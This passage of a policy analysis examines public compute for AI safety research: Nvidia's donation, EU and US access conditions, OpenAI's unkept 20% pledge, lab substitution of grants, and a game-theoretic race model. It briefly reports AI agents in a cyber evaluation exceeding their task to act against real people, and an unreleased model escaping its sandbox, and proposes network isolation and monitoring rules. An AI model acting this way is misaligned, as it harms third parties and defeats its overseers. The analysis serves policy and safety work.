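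Dependence on Nvidia's chips is a weaker objection, because British researchers already rely on them in Isambard-AI. The donation mainly changes who pays for the hardware and perhaps who decides. The software is also becoming less of a constraint. According to ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, the company gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in November 2026, so OpenShell's users will now govern it. BOLD also has an alternative supplier in AMD, which plans to provide up to £5 million of support, including compute, over the lab's first 18 months, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*.

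The bigger practical risk is that the compute arrives late or stops. Most of Nvidia's earlier gift to NAIRR was on pause by September 2025. A shortage of money is unlikely to disrupt the British donation, which is worth less than 0.2 per cent of the $150 billion that Nvidia's board added to its share buyback programme in September 2026. But a company's priorities or leadership can change within five years. Huang resigned on 12 November, less than a month after announcing the donation, and the board reinstated him later that month.

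If Nvidia delivers the compute, it will provide far more than any scheme described so far has reserved for safety, even at the $4.50 rate. That is worth giving Nvidia some influence over which subjects are studied, provided that other funders keep paying for work it has less reason to support. The British government could reduce that influence by asking the AI Security Institute to select the projects. The institute already has reviewers, criteria and several hundred unfunded applications from the Alignment Project's first round.

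## Attaching safety conditions to access: EU supercomputers and US federal land

Conditionality requires recipients of compute to follow stated practices to get or keep access, such as testing a model before release or protecting its parameters from theft, whereas an earmark specifies what the compute is for. The European Union admits only "trustworthy and ethical" AI projects to its public supercomputers but has never defined that phrase in the rule itself. The United States set more precise terms for private data centres on federal land, but they lasted six months.

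### The EU's rule on trustworthy AI

The EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). In September 2023 the European Commission announced that start-ups working on trustworthy AI would be able to train models on them. EuroHPC's founding regulation did not allow for this, so the EU amended it in 2024 with Regulation 2024/1732. The amendment (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative*, 2024) creates "AI factories", which each combine a supercomputer suited to training large models with a data centre and expert support. Europe now has 19 of them in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to slides from EuroHPC JU.

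The safety condition is a single sentence in Article 16, which makes only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" models, systems and applications that are "in line with Union values" eligible for access. The regulation defines an AI factory and an AI-optimised supercomputer, but not "trustworthy", "ethical" or "Union values". EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the detailed access conditions, which must include dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. The regulation sets no penalty for a company that wins computing time with a trustworthy proposal and then builds something else.

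The preamble describes the EU's AI Act as the source of guardrails, so the Council may have thought a fuller definition was unnecessary. The Council was more specific about the companies that supply the machines. The board can, for security reasons, restrict which suppliers take part, and it must consider supply-chain security when it chooses one.

It is also unclear how much computing time the rule covers. The EU pays up to half the cost of each AI-optimised machine and gets at most half the time on it. The board sets its special conditions under the article that governs the EU's share, so those conditions may not bind the countries that allocate the rest.

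### What applicants have to show

LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, offers companies three kinds of access. "Playground" gives beginners a small amount of computing time, available within two working days. "Fast Lane" gives experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days. "Large Scale" is for projects that need more and has two cut-off dates a month. All three are free for small and medium-sized AI companies, while other industrial users can pay for what they use.

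In its answers to applicants' questions, EuroHPC JU lists three general duties for users of the AI factories, none of which concerns safety. Users must acknowledge the resources in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and submit a report when the allocation ends. A separate call for scientific projects has a technical review and a peer review by experts. According to EuroHPC JU, the reviewers score projects on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation. A reviewer could mark down a dangerous project for its impact, but none of the three criteria covers whether the model will be trustworthy. Each call also has its own terms of reference, which may add an ethics check.

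No refusal under the trustworthiness rule appears to be public, so applicants cannot learn from past decisions what the rule excludes. A thorough review is unlikely in four working days. Reviewers can confirm a company's size and technical plan in that time, but the proposed model hasn't been trained yet, so they would have to judge its safety from a description.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered a larger award on clearer terms. A European company or consortium could win up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Applicants had to show a record of building large models and commit to complying with the AI Act, practising open science and giving the community broad access to the results. The AI Act binds companies anyway, so the commitment to comply mostly gives EuroHPC a contractual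 remedy alongside the legal one. The openness commitment could reduce safety if it means publishing the model's parameters, because others could then tamper with the model.

In July 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) also opened a call for AI gigafactories, larger facilities that will serve researchers, public bodies and businesses. Their operators will need rules for users too, and could include a more precise condition than the one in Article 16.

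### Executive Order 14141

President Biden issued Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres capable of training frontier models. The companies would own the buildings and chips and pay all the costs, including the market value of the land. In return, the government offered a suitable site, faster permits and help with connecting to the electricity grid.

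The order, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), listed terms for the leases. Four of them bear on safety or on access to compute:

- Companies had to follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would also protect the parameters of models at the site.
- Companies that owned or ran the data centres had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to support research and evaluations on the models there, in order to assess national security and other significant risks.
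- Companies had to report their investors and limit the involvement of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds.
- Companies had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups and small firms on non-discriminatory terms.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site on federal land, including a model trained in a private data centre once the company moved a copy there. The order required companies to cooperate with the tests, but it did not require a particular result or set a level of risk at which a company had to delay a release.

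The order called for regulations, with penalties, to protect computing hardware at the sites, but it named no penalty for refusing to cooperate with model evaluations. The government would have had to rely on the lease to enforce that cooperation. The departments could also leave out terms they judged inconsistent with national defence, national security or the public interest.

The spare capacity was for commercial use, so start-ups would presumably have had to pay for it. The order did not set a price or reserve any of the capacity for safety research.

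### What replaced the terms

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through section 4 of Executive Order 14318 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Construction under the order was not due to start until January 2026, so its terms never applied to a working data centre.

Section 3 of the new order offers financial support instead. According to the text in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, this could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to buy a project's output. The section mentions national security in general terms but does not require companies to protect model parameters or submit models for testing. A developer may therefore receive public money without an evaluation agreement, whereas under Biden's order it would have covered its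 own costs and accepted one.

The government later returned to model testing through voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, arranged voluntary evaluations with developers. The White House had started to reconsider its hands-off policy after Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. The administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models. Unlike the leases, voluntary agreements can cover a model wherever a company trains it, but a company can withdraw from one without putting a data centre at risk.

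### Four kinds of condition

The EU rule and the American leases were meant to control different things. A condition can apply to the research topic, how a project is conducted, the facility's security, or the recipient's practice across all its work. The table shows what a funder could check in each case and what it could do about a breach.

| Subject of the condition | Example | What the funder can check | Possible sanction |
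|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic | The EU's rule on trustworthy proposals | Proposals, reports and publications | Reject the application or cancel unused hours |
| Conduct of the project | No open internet access for AI agents | Network settings, logs and running programs | Stop the program or suspend the account |
| Security of the facility | Standards for protecting model parameters on federal land | Buildings, equipment and responses to simulated attacks | Impose a penalty or end the lease |
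| All the recipient's work | Safety tests on every model a company releases | Company disclosures, audits and staff reports | Withdraw compute, demand repayment or refuse future awards |

A funder can easily check a project's topic in the application, but will struggle to confirm later that the project kept to it. The operator's records show how many chips a project used and for how long, but not why. A program that trains a model to resist attack can look much like one that trains it to write better advertisements. The funder therefore depends on reports, and reads the final one only after the project has used its computing time.

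The operator can enforce rules on conduct much more easily, because the project runs on the operator's machine. It can block a connection or stop a program within minutes. The University of Bristol could extend its existing power to stop programs on Isambard-AI to cover unsafe experiments.

Security rules have to apply to whoever controls the building. That would have been the company on federal land, but at a public supercomputer it is mostly the operator, because a researcher can protect a password and a downloaded copy of a model but cannot decide who enters the machine room.

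None of the programmes covered so far requires recipients of compute to follow safety practices in all their work. Executive Order 14141 came closest, but a developer could have kept its riskiest model in a private data centre and put a less capable one on the federal site. An inspector who saw only the federal site could not have known. Legislation such as California's SB 53 is better suited to covering all of a developer's work, because it applies to the largest developers whether or not they receive state support.

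### A conduct rule for agent experiments

The UK AI Security Institute's own tests show what a rule on conduct might contain. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and they used it against real targets in a small number of runs.

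The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed to tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time, and reassess the design of the tests and the environments in which agents run before restarting them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 1 October 2026) reports that the institute has made these changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most evaluations. The institute calls this the first phase and says that work remains.

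These changes apply only to the institute, but the operator of a public machine could require them of its users. An agent would start with no outside connection, and the project would have to justify each service it wanted to open. The operator could enforce this through the network. Someone would have to watch the agent's actions during the run, probably with automated alerts, and have authority to stop it. The operator could test this with an unannounced drill. Before the run, a person outside the project would look for ways the agent could complete its task by acting outside the test. The operator could ask to see the review, though paperwork would not prove that the reviewer had thought hard.

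The rule could also copy the institute's response to its own failure. A team that had an incident would pause the risky part of its work, report what happened, fix the fault and resume. Researchers would be more willing to report trouble if the usual penalty were a pause of a few weeks rather than the loss of the whole award.

Tighter controls can make safety tests less accurate. An agent tested without internet access may perform worse than it would for a criminal who gave it access, so the test could understate the danger. Researchers can build imitation websites and servers for it to attack, but this takes engineering time and the imitations may be poor. The rule should therefore cover only agents that can run code or reach other systems, and not projects such as training transcoders on a small model, which involve no agent.

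The AI Security Institute has not proposed any such requirement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers. Public funders can go further on their own machines without a new law by adding the requirement to the contract that users already sign.

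### When a condition binds

Nobody has to accept free compute. A condition changes a recipient's behaviour only if access is worth more than compliance costs and the recipient has no cheaper unconditional source. Let B be the value to the recipient of the work it would do with the compute, P the price of the same compute from the cheapest unconditional source, and C the cost of compliance. With the grant, the recipient gains B − C. Without it, the recipient either buys the compute and gains B − P, or drops the work and gains nothing. It accepts the condition when

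B − C > max(B − P, 0), which is the same as C < min(B, P).

A funder therefore cannot impose a condition that costs more than the market price on a recipient able to pay that price. A recipient that cannot raise the money will accept any cost up to the full value of the work. If a condition only repeats what the recipient already does, C is zero, so the recipient will always accept it and nothing will change.

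A start-up offered 1 million GPU-hours, the Sovereign AI maximum, would receive compute worth $3 million at the August 2026 price. If the conduct rule above needed two engineers for a year at $200,000 each, and the funder also required ten agent evaluations at $30,000 each (the upper end of the costs reported earlier), compliance would cost $700,000. The start-up should accept, because the same compute would cost $1.38 million even at the lowest rate in IntuitionLabs' list, $1.38 an hour.

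A condition on all the company's work would be harder to sustain. If it also delayed the start-up's main product by three months, at running costs of $500,000 a month, the total cost of complying would rise to $2.2 million. The start-up would accept the condition at August's rental price. In January, when an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour, it would have done better to refuse and rent the compute itself. These costs are illustrative, but they show that a fall in rental prices can give companies reason to refuse a condition strict enough to matter.

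Other public programmes can also weaken a safety condition. If one government attached demanding safety terms to a large award and another offered a similar award without them, a company eligible for both would have little reason to accept the terms. Some start-ups already have more than one public source, since Britain is on EuroHPC JU's list of countries whose applicants can use the EU's share of time on machines bought before 2020. Fast Lane offers small European AI companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours, worth $150,000 if each hour is worth the same as an H100 hour, which is too little to replace a grant of 1 million hours.

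The funder's leverage also shrinks as the recipient uses its hours. A start-up with 100,000 hours left has only $300,000 of compute to lose, and none once training is over. The riskiest decision, whether to release the model, comes after that. A funder that wants a say in the release would need a contract that provides for repayment, or would have to make future awards depend on past conduct. Releasing the hours in instalments would help only while training continued.

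One million GPU-hours is a trivial inducement for a frontier developer. A company with 100,000 H100s can supply that much itself in ten hours. The award would cover 1.4% of a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in the award's value, $3 million, in just over two days. If the condition delayed a product by longer than that, the award might not be worth having.

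Land is a stronger inducement because developers often lack sites for their chips and the power to run them. At $3 an hour each, 100,000 H100s would rent for $7.2 million a day. Opening a data centre that size one month early could therefore bring in about $216 million before expenses, and cooperating with model evaluations would probably cost far less. Executive Order 14141 might have given developers enough reason to accept its evaluation terms if federal sites were really quicker than private ones, though its requirements for clean electricity and American-made chips would have offset part of that advantage. By offering other developers financial support without the evaluation terms, the government itself created a cheaper alternative to accepting them.

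Britain's AI Security Institute lacks such leverage and tests new models under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent. Free time on a British supercomputer would be unlikely to change a developer's decision in such a dispute.

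### The case for steering compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader argument for using compute as a policy tool. It identifies data, algorithms and compute as the main technical inputs to AI. Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects that only one user can occupy at a time.

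They argue that four properties make compute a practical place to intervene. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, since an owner can refuse to let someone use a chip. It is quantifiable in chips, hours or operations. Finally, a handful of companies dominate several steps in the supply chain for advanced chips, so governments have only a few points to watch.

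Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, to enforce rules against reckless development, and to influence which systems developers build. Sastry and colleagues call the last of these allocation. A government could give more compute to beneficial uses so that they advance faster than harmful ones, spread capacity more widely within and between countries, change the overall pace of progress, or pool resources in a joint project. They describe these as options, not recommendations, and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

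The argument supports public compute for safety research fairly well. If defences against misuse advance more slowly than the capability to cause harm, giving more computing hours to people who build defences could narrow the gap. The funder only needs good research projects that would not otherwise get the hours, and does not have to forbid anything or persuade a frontier developer to take part.

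It gives weaker support to conditions on how recipients behave. An operator can shut a user out of its own machine, but the user can still rent compute elsewhere at the market price, which is P in the leverage test. The concentrated supply chain would help a government that wanted to control every large purchase of chips, but not a university deciding how to share a few thousand of them. The operator of a public machine also still needs people who understand the experiments, because counting the hours used does not show what they were used for.

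### The burden on small users

The fixed costs of compliance weigh most on users with the smallest awards. The $700,000 in the start-up example is 23% of the value of 1 million GPU-hours, but more than four times the value of a full Fast Lane award. An academic with 10,000 hours, worth $30,000, could not pay for a single engineer. If every user had to meet the same terms, large companies would comply easily and small laboratories would drop out, which would defeat the purpose of sharing the machine.

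Sastry and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and propose, among other safeguards, excluding small-scale AI computing from compute governance. For public compute, this would exempt almost everyone. For example, the start-up's 1 million hours amount to about 1.4 × 10^24 operations at the rate used earlier, far below the thresholds in laws aimed at frontier models.

A threshold in GPU-hours would miss small projects that are still dangerous. The same paper lists, among the limits of its approach, specialised models that need little compute but have harmful capabilities. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave can take less than an hour on one GPU, and the agents in the institute's incident did not have to train a new model to cause trouble.

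It would be better to base extra checks on what a team does. Teams would face them if they gave agents network access, trained on data about dangerous pathogens or planned to publish a model with its safeguards removed, however few hours they used. Everyone else would sign the ordinary terms. The operator could also spread the fixed cost by providing one isolated environment and monitoring system for all users. Doctoral students would then have a safe default setup, and companies that wanted different arrangements would pay for their own. Someone would still have to review the exceptions, and projects will wait longer for review if the funder does not pay for reviewers.

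### Political control of research

Whoever defines a safe or ethical project can also use the definition to exclude projects for other reasons. The phrase "in line with Union values" is broad enough to justify rejecting a surveillance tool or a study that embarrasses a government. Definitions can also change quickly, as they already have in US policy. By September 2025, NAIRR's list of focus areas no longer mentioned safety, and Executive Order 14141, issued under one administration, was revoked under the next.

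The leverage test makes this objection more serious. A frontier developer can decline the terms and get compute elsewhere, so conditions most constrain the academics and small non-profits who have no other source. These groups are also the most likely to publish criticism of governments and large companies.

Governments steer research whenever they choose what to fund, with or without safety conditions. Britain's open access call, for example, gave priority to fusion energy and quantum technology. But researchers outside the priority fields can apply again under another heading, so a permanent ban for failing to share a government's values would be much more damaging.

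The more useful reply is to limit what officials can decide. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and recommend substantive and procedural safeguards for any controls. For a public supercomputer, these could include published definitions, written reasons for each refusal, an appeal to a panel outside the ministry and a regular count of refusals on each ground. EuroHPC could adopt all of them without amending its regulation, because the Governing Board already sets the access conditions. California could put them in CalCompute's user rules, which have not been written yet.

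Rules on conduct also leave less room for abuse than rules on topics. An official has to form a view of a study's subject to decide whether the study is ethical, but an operator can block an agent's internet access regardless of whether the study finds the model safe or dangerous.

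## What subsidised compute does inside an AI lab

Compute earmarked for safety can free a lab's own compute for other work, as Nvidia's donation might at BOLD, the Oxford-led laboratory. To detect this, a funder would need to know how much compute the lab used for safety beforehand. Frontier developers have published very little about this, and OpenAI, which made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety, seems not to have kept it.

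### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work, which it hoped to finish within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra compute time between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. The six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not comment,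 but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The pledge was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

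A lab could keep such a promise in full and still give safety research only a small share of its compute. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 H100 equivalents, which was 5.3% of OpenAI's estimated compute in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025.

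### What developers have disclosed since

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety work took up about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The company counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations, among other things, as safety work. No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable share.

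The 6% excludes the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and customers in 2025. If Anthropic's split is similar, safety research gets about 3% of its total compute. The 6% also covers only one week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. As Anthropic points out, safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a low share does not prove that the lab neglects it.

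Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae describes it as safety's share of the R&D compute that AI agents directed, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the agents' share of all R&D compute.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This overhead is separate from the 20% the company promised for safety research in 2023. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute goes to safety research.

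The same month, OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). A lab's safety spending can therefore change abruptly without any subsidy, which makes it hard for a funder to tell what its grant achieved.

### How a lab can substitute a grant for its own spending

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety research and 90 for capability research, which makes models more powerful. A funder gives it 5 more units, earmarked for safety. If the lab keeps its own allocation unchanged, safety rises to 15 and capability stays at 90. The grant is fully additional, meaning none of the safety work it supports would have happened without it. If the lab instead moves 5 of its own units from safety to capability research, safety stays at 10 and capability rises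 to 95. In both cases, the lab can truthfully report that it used the whole grant for safety.

A compute grant for safety can end up expanding capability research even if the lab acts in good faith. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute likes to use a tenth of it for safety, and receives 5 more units for that purpose. It now wants 10.5 units for safety, so it uses the 5 donated units and adds 5.5 of its own. Safety research gains only half a unit, and capability research gains the other 4.5. Quarterly budgets make this easy because managers can give the safety team a smaller increase next time.

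The earmark binds only when the grant exceeds the total compute the lab would have chosen to use for safety, which for this lab happens above about 11 units. With a grant of 20 units, safety compute rises to 20, but the lab can move all 100 of its own units to capability. If it does, safety and capability each gain 10 units.

A funder can make substitution harder by matching only new spending, giving the lab one unit for every unit it adds above its existing 10. Another option is a spending floor, which requires the lab to keep using 10 of its own units for safety to receive the grant. The table shows the results.

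| Arrangement | Lab's own safety compute | Grant | Total safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Grant, lab keeps its own spending | 10 | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Grant, lab withdraws the same amount | 5 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Grant, lab keeps safety at a tenth | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 94.5 |
| Match for new spending, fully used | 15 | 5 | 20 | 85 |
| Grant with a floor of 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 90 |

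Matching gives the best result in the table, but the lab has to give up 5 units of capability research to get it, and may take only part of the offer or none. The baseline is essential because, if the funder matched all safety spending, the lab could cut its own contribution to 5, collect 5 from the funder, and still have 10 units of safety.

A floor is easier for the lab to accept because it requires nothing extra at first, but it shrinks as a share of the lab's compute as the lab grows. If the lab goes from 100 units to 400, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest OpenAI roughly did in 2024, a floor of 10 units falls from 10% of its compute to 2.5%. A floor set as a percentage would avoid this, but no floor based on past spending can show what the lab was planning. A lab that had intended to raise safety to 15 units from its own compute could stay at 10, let the grant supply the other 5, and use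 the 5 it kept for capability work without breaking any rule.

### Evidence of additionality

Economists usually estimate the additionality of a research subsidy by comparing firms that received it with similar firms that did not, such as narrowly rejected applicants. This comparison would be very difficult for frontier developers because there are so few of them, and one published week of one company's spending is not enough to establish a trend.

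Even a precise estimate from drug or semiconductor research would be an uncertain guide to AI labs. Many research subsidies help firms that are short of money, but frontier developers can raise billions of dollars and are often shorter of chips and electricity than of money. A donated chip is therefore valuable to them mainly because it frees one of their own for other work. This matters less for smaller and poorer recipients.

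The reporting on OpenAI can support either prediction. Managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for more chips, so a grant made directly to the team might have paid for experiments that would not otherwise have happened. But the same managers set the team's budget every quarter and could have reduced it once outside compute arrived.

### Checking where the compute goes

A match or a floor works only if somebody outside the lab can measure safety compute. Anthropic calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these.

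Counting a lab's chips is easier than checking what they are used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the type and GPU-hours of every workload, and that auditors check the log before the company publishes the totals. They designed this to verify a slowdown in capability research, but a funder could use the same log. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error could be as large as the entire share of R&D that Anthropic reported for safety. Such an audit could confirm a cut in capability research from 66% of compute to 20%, the example they give, but could easily miss a lab moving a few per cent of its compute away from safety.

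The lab could also meet a safety floor without running any new experiments, by relabelling an existing project that makes a model both safer and more useful as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, count doubtful cases as capability research. They would even consider counting narrow safety work as capability research if the boundary proved too hard to judge. Counting safety work this way would suit a cap on capability research but not a grant that rewards safety, though a funder could still borrow the rule for doubtful cases.

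Some proposals would require AI developers to devote a minimum share of compute to safety without offering them a grant. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, would set that share at a quarter once models reach that score on Epoch's index of capabilities. Tying the requirement to capability is sensible, because the need for safety work should grow as models become more capable. The 25% figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence for how much compute AI developers need to devote to it.

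*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason for caution about low minimum safety requirements. It models regulation as a minimum safety investment required of the company that builds a general-purpose model, the specialists who adapt it, or both. The company moves first, and it may leave some of the safety work to the specialists if a rule obliges them to reach a certain level anyway.

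### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

Substitution concerns one lab, but a subsidy can also change how hard rival labs compete. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what happens when the price of compute changes for developers racing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, Xp, and safety, Xs. Its performance is

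p = B · Xp^β.

B measures how productive the developer is, and β how fast performance grows with compute. At β = 0.5, four times as much compute doubles performance. Safety follows a similar rule with one addition:

s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ).

The variable s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and α play the same roles as B and β. The last term makes more powerful systems harder to keep safe when θ is positive. If θ is 1.5, a 1% gain in performance lowers s by about 1.5%. If θ is negative, more powerful systems are safer, as might be true of self-driving cars, which customers will not buy unless they are both capable and safe.

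A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer loses an amount d. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none does. Each developer then maximises

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would want to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. They could not solve the equations in general, so they used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them. They acknowledge that this isn't a mathematical proof.

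### When cheaper compute lowers safety

For identical developers, cheaper compute lowers safety exactly when θ > α/β. The condition is reversed in the paper's introduction, but the equations and formal claim support this version.

Multiplying both safety and performance compute by c changes the odds of avoiding a disaster by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, doubling both multiplies the odds by 0.84 if θ = 1.5, and by 1.19 if θ = 0.5. If θ = 1.5, a developer that doubled its performance compute would need 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep the odds constant.

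Developers do not keep the same division when the price falls, however. For two identical developers in the main version of the model, setting the benefit of the last unit in each use equal to its price gives

Xs/Xp = αh ÷ β(¼ − θh), where h = (½ + d)/(1 + s).

The quantity h is what a developer stands to lose in a disaster, multiplied by its own probability of causing one. When disaster becomes more likely, h rises and the developer moves towards safety, but not enough to restore the original odds. The table shows the effect of halving the price of all compute, with α = β = 0.5, d = 1, and A set so that each developer starts with odds of 19 to 1.

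| | Safety's share of compute | Odds that a developer avoids disaster |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5, original price | 35% | 19 |
| θ = 1.5, half price | 39% | 17.5 |
| θ = 0.5, original price | 26% | 19 |
| θ = 0.5, half price | 24% | 21.3 |

The changes are small, but the safety share moves in the opposite direction from safety. With θ = 1.5, developers devote more of their compute to safety and still become more dangerous. A real lab's safety share could likewise rise because its systems are getting riskier and it is trying to keep up, so published percentages alone could mislead funders.

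### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead subsidise compute for only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1, provided developers lose something in a disaster. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop racing and spend its subsidised compute on safety. A modest subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because the rivals are still in the race.

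The result depends on the prize being a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that also values better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it after its rivals fell behind. This is a serious limitation, because real customers pay more for better models. The analysis also leaves out the other dangers of giving one company such a lead.

If the subsidy is moderate, it matters who gets it. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and let whichever is subsidised pay half price. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and helping the leader makes the other cut corners to keep up. If any developer can cause a disaster, it is then better to help the weaker one. When θ is fairly high, close competition is more dangerous, and subsidising the leader relieves some of the pressure on that developer. At still higher values,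 the best policy is no subsidy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the weaker developer whenever θ is above −1.

The model supports favouring the more cautious developer, meaning the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, only in some cases. Subsidising the cautious developer is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the cautious developer's rival is sufficiently overconfident. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the overconfident developer may do more good. The rule of favouring the cautious developer also fails when any developer can cause the disaster.

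Caution can instead mean that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case, subsidising the less cautious developer is often better. The cautious developer will not compromise much on safety even if it falls behind, but its rival will take more risks if it does, so giving the rival a lead reduces its temptation to cut corners. This is a strange policy to defend in public, and it requires the funder to know parameter values that nobody knows.

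Halving the price of compute for a real frontier developer would also be expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so covering half its bill would cost almost $5 billion a quarter.

### Testing the assumptions

Compute is the model's only input, but safety research also needs people with good ideas. If a lab has too few of them, extra chips will not help much, and α will be low. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever θ exceeds 0.2. When α and β are equal, the threshold is 1. A grant that paid for researchers as well as chips might therefore do more for safety than chips alone. Treating compute as the only input may become more realistic as AI systems take over more of the research. If agents can do good safety research, a lab can turn compute into research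 with fewer people. According to Infobae, Anthropic says its model Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI R&D.

The parameters are a bigger difficulty because nobody has measured them for these risks. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that performance grows with compute according to a power law, and more limited evidence that scores on some safety benchmarks do too. They also cite a finding that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. That suggests α and β may be close, but it does not measure θ, and a score on a harmlessness benchmark is very different from the odds of avoiding a disaster. The experiments by Tice and colleagues, described earlier, measured how much a safety method reduced performance, whereas θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

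The model is therefore useful for showing that cheaper compute could reduce safety, and what that would depend on. A government can't use it to determine whether today's developers are above or below the threshold. The model has only one round, so developers can't learn, enter the race or leave it. It also assumes that every developer knows its rivals' characteristics.

### An earmarked subsidy in the same model

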